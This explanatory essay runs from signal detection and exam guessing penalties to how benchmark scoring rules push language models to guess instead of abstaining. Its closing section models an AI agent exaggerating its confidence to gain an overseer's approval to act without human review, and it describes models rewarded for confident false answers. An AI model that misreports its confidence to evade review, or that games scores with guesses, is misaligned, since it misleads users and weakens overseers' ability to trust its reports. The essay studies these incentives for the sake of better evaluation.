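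A model with a loss weight fitted the choices far better than one with curved values alone. The fitted weights ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 and averaged 2.74. With straight-line values, the lowest and highest weights would put the confidence thresholds at 66% and 82%, so two people who were both 75% sure could place opposite bets. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers is therefore risky if the groups differ in how much they mind losing.

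Caution about errors depends partly on the situation, so a tester can't apply 2.74, or any other single measurement, everywhere. In four experiments, Walasek and Stewart (2014, *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*) changed the range of gains and losses that people saw while making their choices. Depending on the range, people gave losses more weight than gains, the same weight or less.

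### Does the better measure fix the problem?

The obvious fix is to look at bets after wrong answers too. If a high bet on a right answer counts as a hit and a high bet on a wrong answer counts as a false alarm, the formulas for d′ and the criterion can be applied to the bets. This second d′, called wagering sensitivity, measures how well a person's bets separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Her wagering criterion measures her general reluctance to bet high.

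Fleming and Dolan's model predicted that larger stakes would mostly raise the wagering criterion and barely change wagering sensitivity. The criterion did rise, but for the faintest letters, wagering sensitivity also fell, from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks. Participants did equally well on the word task in both, but they were worse at telling which of their answers were right when the stakes were higher.

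Nobody knows quite why. Changing the criterion can distort this measure, because its bell-curve assumptions don't hold exactly for bets, but according to the model that distortion should have made sensitivity rise slightly as people grew more cautious. Fleming and Dolan also considered whether thinking about so much money interfered with people's ability to monitor themselves. That might be right, but the word task should then have suffered too, and it didn't. They also point out that mistaken bets, low on a right answer or high on a wrong one, rose from 34% in the £1 blocks to 45% in the £10 blocks. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because caution alone produces more low bets on right answers.

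With only 13 participants, the size of the drop is uncertain. But consciousness researchers use faint stimuli more than any others, and even a researcher who had switched to the better measure could have concluded that awareness was lower in the £10 blocks.

Another option is to let people bet either on their own answer or on a random process, with nothing to lose in either case, as Dienes and Seth did. If the random process pays the same prize half the time, a person should choose her own answer whenever p is above 0.5, whatever weight she gives to losses. (Paying in lottery tickets avoids the effect of risk aversion in the same way.) In their experiment with letter strings, ordinary wagers varied with people's risk aversion, but choices between the answer and the random process did not.

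The new method reproduced the original finding. When people chose to bet on the random process, their judgements about the letter strings were right more often than chance. So people do seem to have some knowledge that they can use without trusting it, even after researchers have removed the fear of losing.

*Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* tried a simpler remedy, telling participants that it was fine to bet high all the time and asking them not to bet low all the time. Such an instruction works against loss aversion, but the experimenter can't tell whether it corrects for it too little or too much.

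### Blank answers in exams

Answering a question in a multiple-choice exam that deducts marks for errors is much like placing a high bet, which students can decline by leaving a blank. Fleming and Dolan describe a 2007 experiment by Higham in which people took a scholastic aptitude test and could omit questions. Scores fell when the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and Higham attributed the drop to a stricter criterion for answering.

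Examiners usually set the penalty so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. On a question with n options, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, which is a full point for two options and a quarter of a point for five. The Dutch medical progress test, described in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, has used this rule for 200-question tests that about 10,000 students sit four times a year.

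On a five-option question, a student who guesses blindly has a 20% chance of gaining one point and an 80% chance of losing a quarter, which comes to zero. But students rarely know nothing. If she can rule out one option, her average gain from guessing among the rest is

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625

That is small, but it grows quickly with each more option she can rule out. The last column below shows the value of the same guess to someone who weights losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains.

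| Options she can't rule out | Chance of being right | Average gain in points | Value to a loss-averse student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The loss-averse student answers only if she is at least 41% sure, so she leaves the question blank until she has narrowed it down to two options. If she has narrowed it down to three, leaving it blank loses her a sixth of a point on average, and her blank looks the same as that of a student who has never heard of the topic. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, reports that examiners first published a version of the correction in 1920. Critics have objected ever since that it ignores partial knowledge, treating students as either knowing an answer completely or guessing blindly.

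A penalty for wrong answers can't change anyone's rank if everyone answers every question. On a 20-question test with a quarter-point penalty, a student with R right answers scores R − (20 − R)/4, or 1.25R − 5, which puts students in the same order as R does. The penalty affects the ranking only because some students leave blanks. That is partly the intention, since a student who knows nothing and leaves a blank can't move up by luck. But the ranking then also depends on who is willing to guess.

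### How much knowledge the blanks contain

A tester can check whether people know the answers to questions they left blank by asking again and requiring an answer. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, did this with 406 people and 20 history questions from practice papers for the SAT II, a set of American college admission tests. Some participants lost a quarter of a point for each error and others lost nothing, while blanks scored zero for everyone. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess was worth a sixteenth of a point on average under the penalty, and anyone trying to get the highest average score should have answered every question.

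When wrong answers carried no penalty, all but one of 102 participants answered every question. Under the penalty, men left an average of 1.57 questions blank and women left 2.84. Later in the session, participants faced the same questions again without the option to skip. They got 39% of the previously skipped questions right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Each skipped question had therefore lowered their scores by about 0.24 points on average.

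A second look at the questions doesn't explain this, because people who had faced no penalty did not score higher the second time. People did have partial knowledge of the questions they had left blank, but most of their forced answers were wrong.

Differences in knowledge didn't explain why women in Baldiga's study skipped more questions. Among people who got the same number right when they had to answer every question, women scored nearly half a point lower than men when they could skip questions. That put them almost five places lower in a ranking of about 150 people. After Baldiga accounted for the number of skipped questions, the remaining difference between men and women was not statistically reliable.

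Confidence did not explain why women left more questions blank either. Participants estimated how likely each of their answers was to be right, under a payment scheme designed to reward honesty, and men and women gave similar estimates. Attitudes to risk accounted for less than half of the difference in blanks, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*. In another part of the session, participants could accept or decline gambles with the same gains and losses as the history questions but with stated odds, and women declined more of them.

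The confidence figures suggest that ordinary loss aversion alone doesn't explain why participants skipped questions, whether they were men or women. On the questions they skipped, participants put their average chance of being right at between 54% and 62%, depending on the group. Their forced answers show that they were too optimistic. But with a quarter-point penalty, someone who believes she is 60% likely to be right should skip only if she weights losses more than six times as heavily as gains, so a loss weight of 2.74 wouldn't be enough to make her skip.

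Baldiga suggests that people may differ in whether they are bothered more by giving a wrong answer or by skipping a question they would have answered correctly. The experiment could not test this idea, but it fits the earlier evidence from perception experiments, where participants seemed to care more about being right than about earning the most.

The description of the test also affected how many questions people left blank. When the experimenter introduced the questions as SAT material and converted the scores to the SAT scale, the average number of blanks fell from 2.00 to 1.06 for men and from 3.68 to 2.04 for women, even though the payoffs were equivalent. Perhaps the name reminded people of the standard advice to guess after eliminating an option.

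### Do women always leave more blanks?

Much of the research on omission compares men and women, and the early results can suggest a fixed difference. *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) uses data from about 10,000 maths tests in which wrong answers always scored zero. A blank also scored zero on half of the questions but earned a point on the other half. Women left significantly more blanks than men when blanks earned a point. The scheme never deducted points, so students who answered those questions risked only the point they were certain to get for a blank.

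The pattern is less regular in other subjects. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* uses records from Turkish college admissions, where students specialize in different tracks. In the quantitative track, women left more blanks than men, especially on maths and on difficult questions, but the gap reversed in literature. The other tracks showed no significant difference. Gioia (2024), in *Concepts and Calculations*, found a reversal within a single topic. With a penalty for errors, women were more likely than men to skip questions that required a calculation, but they answered more of the questions about whether a concept was true.

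So willingness to guess varies with the material, and probably with how able people believe they are in it. It isn't simply a trait that women have less of. Gioia found that attitudes to risk helped to explain the gap on calculations, and that differences in confidence also contributed to her results.

Leaving more questions blank doesn't always lower scores. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) gave more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university a final exam with penalties for wrong answers on only one part, and randomly varied which questions carried the penalties. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Able students did relatively better under the penalties, and more of the able students were women.

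Akyol, Key and Krishna modelled the decision to answer in the Turkish university entrance exam. They found that discouraging guesses with penalties made scores considerably more accurate. They also found that women and able students were more averse to risk, which is a concern in an exam meant to find able students, but the effect on scores was small. They conclude that the penalties are worth keeping.

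These findings are less contradictory than they look, because an exam can produce a clear difference in blanks and hardly any difference in marks. A student who leaves a question blank loses only what she would have gained, on average, by answering. If she can rule out one option out of five, that is a sixteenth of a point. In Baldiga's experiment the loss was nearly four times as large, because there were only four options and people knew more about the questions they skipped.

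### Taking the penalty away

In Baldiga's experiment, participants left no questions blank when there was no penalty for wrong answers. Chile dropped the deduction for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) reports that this change narrowed the gap between men's and women's scores among the most able students. The exam had university places at stake, so it usefully complements a laboratory test worth a few dollars. The policy change wasn't a randomized experiment, however, and other differences between one year's students and the next could have contributed.

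Some people skip questions even when wrong answers carry no penalty. Baldiga describes a study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai of high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even though errors weren't penalized and the instructions told everyone to guess. Mondak and Anderson found a similar pattern in political surveys, which don't deduct points. Men were more likely to give an uninformed answer and women to choose "don't know", and this difference explained 20–40% of the apparent gender gap in political knowledge. Something other than the scoring rule must have discouraged these people from guessing.

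Removing the penalty lets cautious students show their partial knowledge, but it also makes scores depend more on luck. A student who knows none of the answers on a 20-question, five-option test will get four right on average by guessing, and may get six or seven if she is lucky.

Elimination testing instead lets students show partial knowledge without having to guess an answer. They mark the options they are confident are wrong and earn credit for ruling them out. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared the method with ordinary penalties and found a 28.3% average reduction in the percentage of students who left at least one question blank. Average grades did not rise, but the aim is to measure what students know, and marks can be distributed more fairly without changing the average.

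*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* likewise found no disadvantage for women under a scheme that combined penalties with credit for partial knowledge. It also describes an earlier study in which first-year male students had an advantage on SAT questions when guessing carried no penalty. The difference was no longer statistically significant when students also had to rate their confidence in each answer. This suggests that penalties alone don't explain gender differences in scores, and that men who guess freely may benefit when wrong answers aren't penalized.

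### When observers record other people's behaviour

Consequences can also change what people report about someone else. Schools and clinics often have someone watch a child and record each instance of a behaviour, and other people use the counts to decide whether a treatment is working. Lerman, Tetreault and colleagues (2010), in *Applying Signal-Detection Theory to the Study of Observer Accuracy and Bias*, asked 61 people to record aggression while watching videos of staged interactions between a teacher and a child. In the first experiment, brief feedback and consequences for scoring accurately both reliably biased the observers' records.

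Consequences for accuracy can make people biased because a reward seldom covers misses and false alarms equally. An observer who earns credit only for the aggressive acts she catches should record doubtful cases too, while one whose supervisor criticizes her for recording harmless shoves should leave doubtful cases out. The bettors and the students mostly held back, but an observer can be led to report too much as easily as too little.

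Lerman and colleagues expected a more specific definition of aggression to reduce the bias, but it made only a moderate difference. A clear definition settles some borderline cases, but the consequences still influence how the observer records the rest. With staged videos, a researcher can establish what happened and count false alarms as well as hits. In an ordinary classroom, the observer's record is often the only one, so a change in the count could come from the child's behavior or from the observer's criterion.

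## What do benchmark scoring rules lead language models to report?

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of these rules give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." When Baldiga's participants took a test scored this way, all but one answered every question.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such rules have a similar effect on language models, and that this helps explain why models still produce so many hallucinations (plausible but false statements). In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

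### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The other guesses and gets four of them right. The guesser scores 64 and the more honest model scores 60, even though the guesser also gave 36 false answers.

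Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks score abstention. Nine of them, including tests of graduate-level science and of software repair, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each response from 1 to 10, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

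A scoring rule can affect what a model reports even if the model has no goal of scoring well. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If only right answers earn points, this training reinforces lucky guesses but never abstentions. Benchmarks also give developers a reason to keep whichever version ranks highest. The algebra shows which behaviour the scoring rule favours, but not how much of the hallucination in real systems the rule causes.

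The errors originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, rather than in the scoring rule. Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They show that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scoring rules matter later, when further training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

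### Putting a price on errors

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. With L = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with L = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a tester can choose a threshold and calculate the penalty from it. The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3. The exam penalty of 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options is a special case, with a threshold of 1/n.

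If a model is 70% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence matches its accuracy, it will get about 70 of them right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Score for answering all 100 | Score for abstaining on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 0 |

A tester who wants to avoid negative scores can create the same incentives by giving partial credit for "I don't know". Adding L to the score for each answer and then dividing by 1 + L gives 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. The ranking of models stays the same because every score changes by the same formula.

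Penalizing errors is an old idea in both exams and hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues propose a newer step, an open rubric, in which each question includes a sentence giving the threshold and the payoffs. Under a closed rubric, the test-taker has to guess how errors will be scored. They suggest adding these sentences to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would be outnumbered by existing benchmarks.

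When a closed rubric penalizes wrong answers, no model can be best for every tester unless it is never wrong, because a large hidden penalty favours cautious models and a small one favours bold models. With an open rubric, one model can be best at every threshold if it answers exactly the questions where its confidence meets the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

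### Testing open rubrics on frontier models

The 2026 *Nature* version of the paper adds an experiment with four frontier models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. The experiment tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations, a consistency check that replaces a model's answer with "I don't know" when the model gives conflicting answers to the same question.

The check lowered the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 model (its score under a closed rubric) from 0.49 to 0.36 but raised its score under an open rubric from 0.49 to 0.51. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

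Grok 4's open-rubric score of 0.51 is higher than right answers alone could give if it was right on 36% of questions, so abstentions probably earned points too. Half a point for each abstention would fit both figures, and that is the L = 1 schedule on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the check removed about 30 answers in every hundred, of which 13 had been right and 17 wrong. Removing them lowers plain accuracy by 13 points, but it slightly raises the score once an error loses as many points as a right answer earns.

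Without the check, all four models scored below zero when L was 3 or 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. To break even, a model that answers every question must be right 75% of the time at L = 3 and 90% of the time at L = 9.

The choice of rubric also changed which model came out ahead. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models, swapped places once the question stated how errors would count. Three of the 2025 preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI. The company's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that OpenAI's models still hallucinate, though GPT-5 does so much less often.

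### Do models use the payoffs they are given?

An open rubric works as intended only if a model answers more cautiously when the stated penalty rises. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. In their full prompt, they told the model that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong answer and earn 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked it to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

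Whenever the model abstained, the experimenters asked again and required a best guess, as Baldiga did with her participants. The forced guesses make it possible to calculate the share of would-be errors that the model withheld and the share of would-be right answers that it gave.

When abstaining earns points, the threshold for answering is no longer L/(1 + L). Under the scoring above, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than the 0.4 for abstaining if p is above 70%. Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with more extreme rewards and penalties. The thresholds in the table below are calculated the same way.

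| Right answer | Error | "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5 mini responded only partly to the scoring rules, and much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large had almost no effect, though it should have made the model abstain on nearly everything. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points made the model more cautious, but it still gave 68% of its right answers when it would have scored far higher by giving none.

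This result weakens the practical case for error penalties. In theory, a penalty of t/(1 − t) should produce a threshold of t, but GPT-5 mini largely ignored the penalty. Awarding t points for abstention is equivalent in theory, but this evidence suggests it may work better as a prompt. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor changed very little, as the theory predicts, whereas Fleming and Dolan's bettors became more cautious when the stakes rose. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and larger ones may follow the arithmetic more closely.

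Wording that did not change the payoffs also changed the model's behaviour. With the five principles added to the confidence request and the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions rather than 68%, and 36% of its answers were wrong rather than 42%. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the principles had a larger effect than adding a reward for abstaining. The SAT label in Baldiga's experiment had a similar effect on people.

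### The same models under different penalties

The next table shows what each instruction would score per 100 PopQA questions under different scoring rules, calculated from the published share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong. "Permission" means an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no payoffs.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
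|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 45 | 52 | −6 | −110 |
| GPT-5 mini, permission | 23 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 36 | 20 | 16 | −24 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, question only | 56 | 44 | 11 | −78 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, permission | 48 | 23 | 25 | −21 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, full prompt | 48 | 23 | 25 | −20 |

On accuracy alone, Gemini beats GPT-5 mini by about ten points. When both models may abstain and the penalty for an error is 3, GPT-5 mini leads by more than 20. Gemini gets more questions right, but GPT-5 mini abstains on far more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Which model is better depends on how much an error harms the person using it.

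GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 45% to 23% when it was allowed to abstain. Its forced guesses show that it could have answered about 48% of the questions correctly. It withheld more than half of its right answers because the instruction didn't say how uncertain it should be before abstaining. Given the same permission, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

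The full prompt avoids such extremes, but it doesn't score well under its own payoffs. At 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini would score about 34 points per 100 questions and Gemini about 37, while saying "I don't know" every time would score 40. Zong and colleagues judged the prompt mainly by how well it directed abstentions towards questions the models would otherwise get wrong, and it did this better than simple permission to abstain for all three models. A model can improve at this and still answer too often for the stated payoffs.

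### What if nobody states the penalty?

Good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model could learn to be careful whenever it sees a penalty and guess freely the rest of the time. A person who asks a chatbot for the deadline for a lawsuit, for example, will not state a penalty for a wrong date.

A developer could put a default threshold in the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but the right threshold varies with the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends so much on the application. Their stated thresholds are deliberately somewhat arbitrary, so that everyone can at least agree on the rules of the test.

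The PopQA experiment suggests that some caution remains when the prompt doesn't state payoffs. When the prompt contained only the confidence request and the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. When given only the question, it answered 97%, and 53% of those answers were wrong. But the first prompt still told the model to think about evidence and responsibility, and most users won't include that in their prompts any more than they will state payoffs.

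Saying "I don't know" is also a crude way for a model to be honest about its uncertainty. The model can instead give a less precise answer, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme with only three outcomes ignores these options and counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is false throughout.

### When it helps to hide the criteria

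Economists have a more general reason to doubt that testers should publish their scoring rules. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer model a worker who has two tasks and knows better than her employer which one is easier for her. If she knows the pay formula, she concentrates on whichever task pays best for her effort. If she dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will count for more, she divides her effort between them. An employer who needs both tasks done can then do better by keeping her uncertain.

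Hiding an error penalty works differently. Suppose a test-taker thinks the penalty, L, is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The average is 5, so she maximizes her expected score by answering whenever she is more than 83% sure. If L turns out to be 1, she has withheld answers she was 50% to 83% sure of, which would have earned her points on average. If L is 9, she has given answers she was 83% to 90% sure of, which lose points on average. Her compromise threshold suits neither penalty, and the tester learns less about what she knows.

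The argument for secrecy is stronger where developers prepare models for a test. If they know that every question will use L = 3, they can train a model to suit only that threshold. A tester can prevent this by drawing L at random and stating it with each question, so that the model still knows L when it answers. Kalai and colleagues say this would still be fair.

### Training models to state their confidence

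If a model gives an honest probability with each answer, the tester doesn't need to choose a threshold. A user who can tolerate some errors can act on a 60% answer, and one who can't will look for a better source. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this by combining a reward for being right with the squared-error score from weather forecasting. The model produces an answer and a confidence q, and it receives

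reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)²

As with the squared-error score alone, the model earns the highest expected reward by reporting its honest confidence. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

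Damani and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence in an answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Deliberate nonsense therefore has a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Using the squared-error score alone, without the point for correctness, creates a similar problem, because a model that is sure its answer is wrong makes no forecasting error.

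The researchers tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions lacked the evidence for a confident answer. They trained another version on mathematics problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence.

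| Test | Right-or-wrong reward: accuracy | Calibration error | Combined reward: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The 0.37 in the top row equals the model's error rate. The model must have reported near-certainty almost every time, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward corrected most of this while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the HotpotQA figure only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

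These results also give some direct support to the claim that right-or-wrong rewards harm calibration. On the six other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 before any reinforcement learning to 0.46 after training with a right-or-wrong reward. The increase is modest, and on HotpotQA itself the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, largely because the model got many more questions right.

A model trained with the combined reward is still substantially overconfident on unfamiliar material. An average gap of 21 percentage points is too large for a user who needs to rely on its stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

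A developer can instead give a fixed reward for "I don't know" during training, which builds a single confidence threshold for answering into the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The method is simple, but it means the developer decides how cautious the model should be for every user.

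### Can sensitivity and criterion be separated in a model?

Payoffs changed the criterion of the observer in the fog but did not change d′. If language models behave the same way, a tester can correct a score for caution by computing d′.

Shifts in what a model reports are easiest to measure in tasks with two possible answers, which give hit and false-alarm rates directly. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Some prompts described one of the two answers as high-risk. All three models shifted their criterion in the direction appropriate to the stated risk.

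A model might react to the mention of a risk but only slightly to its size. That would reconcile this result with GPT-5 mini's lack of response to a hundredfold penalty, though neither experiment tests the idea directly.

The forced guesses on PopQA allow a similar analysis for open questions. Treat an abstention as the model's way of saying "my answer would be wrong". The share of would-be errors withheld is then the hit rate, and the share of would-be right answers withheld is the false-alarm rate. Putting GPT-5 mini's rates under the four extreme schedules into the standard formulas gives these values:

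| Payoffs (right, error, "I don't know") | d′ | Criterion for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| +1, −1, +40 | 1.22 | −0.15 |

The criterion moved by more than one unit, from a strong bias against abstaining to a slight bias toward it, while d′ hardly changed. The model was about equally good at detecting its likely errors under all four schedules, so the payoffs mostly changed how readily it abstained. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern for people. However, the result comes from one small model, and the forced guess may not always be the answer the model would have given the first time.

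The d′ in the table measures how well a model recognizes its own errors, which depends partly on how good it is at the task. Servajean and Servajean separate the two with a measure called meta-d′, the task sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ shows how much of its evidence the model uses in its ratings, and a ratio of 1 means it uses all of it. Every model's ratio was below 1 on every task. GPT-5 was much better than the other two models at spotting a missing "the", with more than twice their d′, but its ratio wasn't clearly better than theirs.

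Some changes to a model alter its sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, studied temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Temperature spreads or sharpens the probabilities without changing the scores they are computed from, so Cacioli predicted, in a preregistration, that it would shift the criterion. The experiment ran 168,000 trials with three small models at seven temperatures. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.

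The criterion shifted as predicted, but the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. A person sees the same stimulus whatever her criterion, but a model may write a different answer when the temperature changes, so the researcher may be measuring its evidence about a different answer.

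Cacioli also found that the two bell curves had unequal widths in every condition, and that the widths differed more in models trained to follow instructions than they typically do in studies of human memory. If the same is true of GPT-5 mini, the small differences in d′ in its table don't mean much.

Even the corrected measures can rank models differently. At the standard temperature, sensitivity on a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths was 1.97 for Mistral-7B and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at separating right answers from wrong ones and only needs a stricter criterion. But the area under the ROC curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curves, was 0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. Mistral's 1.97 also fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the evidence differently, while the areas changed little.

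## What happens when a report also decides how the reporter is treated?

The payoffs so far have come from rules that compare each answer with the truth. Many reports also lead to a decision about the reporter, such as whether to hire a candidate or let an AI system act on its own. A strictly proper score makes honesty the best strategy for a reporter who cares only about the score, but one who also cares about the decision may do better by misreporting.

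Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, modeled this situation and illustrated it with a small-town mayor who has to choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster how likely rain is. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony is held there.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more and pays the forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared error. The hall pays her a $9 kickback if it is rented. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30% and reports it honestly, she expects $79 and the ceremony goes to the park. If she reports 50%, she expects $75 from the mayor plus $9 from the hall, for a total of $84. She gains by reporting 50% whenever her belief is between 20% and 50%, because a misreport of less than 30 points costs her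 less than $9.

### Why the sum is no longer proper

The straight-line graph that showed whether a rule is proper also shows the problem here. The kickback raises the lines for all reports of 50% or more by $9 and leaves the others unchanged. At a belief of 30%, the line for a report of 50% is now higher than the line for the honest report of 30%.

A benefit that rises smoothly with the report also causes misreporting, even if the benefit is small. Under squared error, a misreport of size d raises the expected penalty by d², but the benefit it brings is roughly proportional to d. When d is small enough, the benefit exceeds the added penalty, so the reporter always gains from some exaggeration. To keep every reporter honest whatever her stake, the benefit would have to be the same for all reports, so the decision would have to ignore them.

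### Choosing an approval rule

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an evaluator who, unlike Boutilier's mayor, can't change what the forecaster earns, because someone else has fixed the score and side payments are impossible. The evaluator can choose only how her decision depends on the report.

Their main example is an AI agent that wants to carry out an action, such as a change to a company's software. It states its confidence r that the action will succeed, and an overseer decides whether to let it proceed without human review. She approves with probability q(r). Approval is worth γ to the agent, and β is the weight it gives to accuracy. Under the squared-error score, an agent whose true belief is p chooses r to maximize

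γ q(r) − β (r − p)²

Only the ratio γ/β matters. A ratio of 0.04 means that approval is worth 4% of the penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong.

Suppose the overseer gains 4 points if an approved action succeeds, loses 6 if it fails, and gets nothing if she refuses. Approving an agent with belief p earns her 4p − 6(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. She wants to approve every agent whose belief is above this break-even belief and none whose belief is below it.

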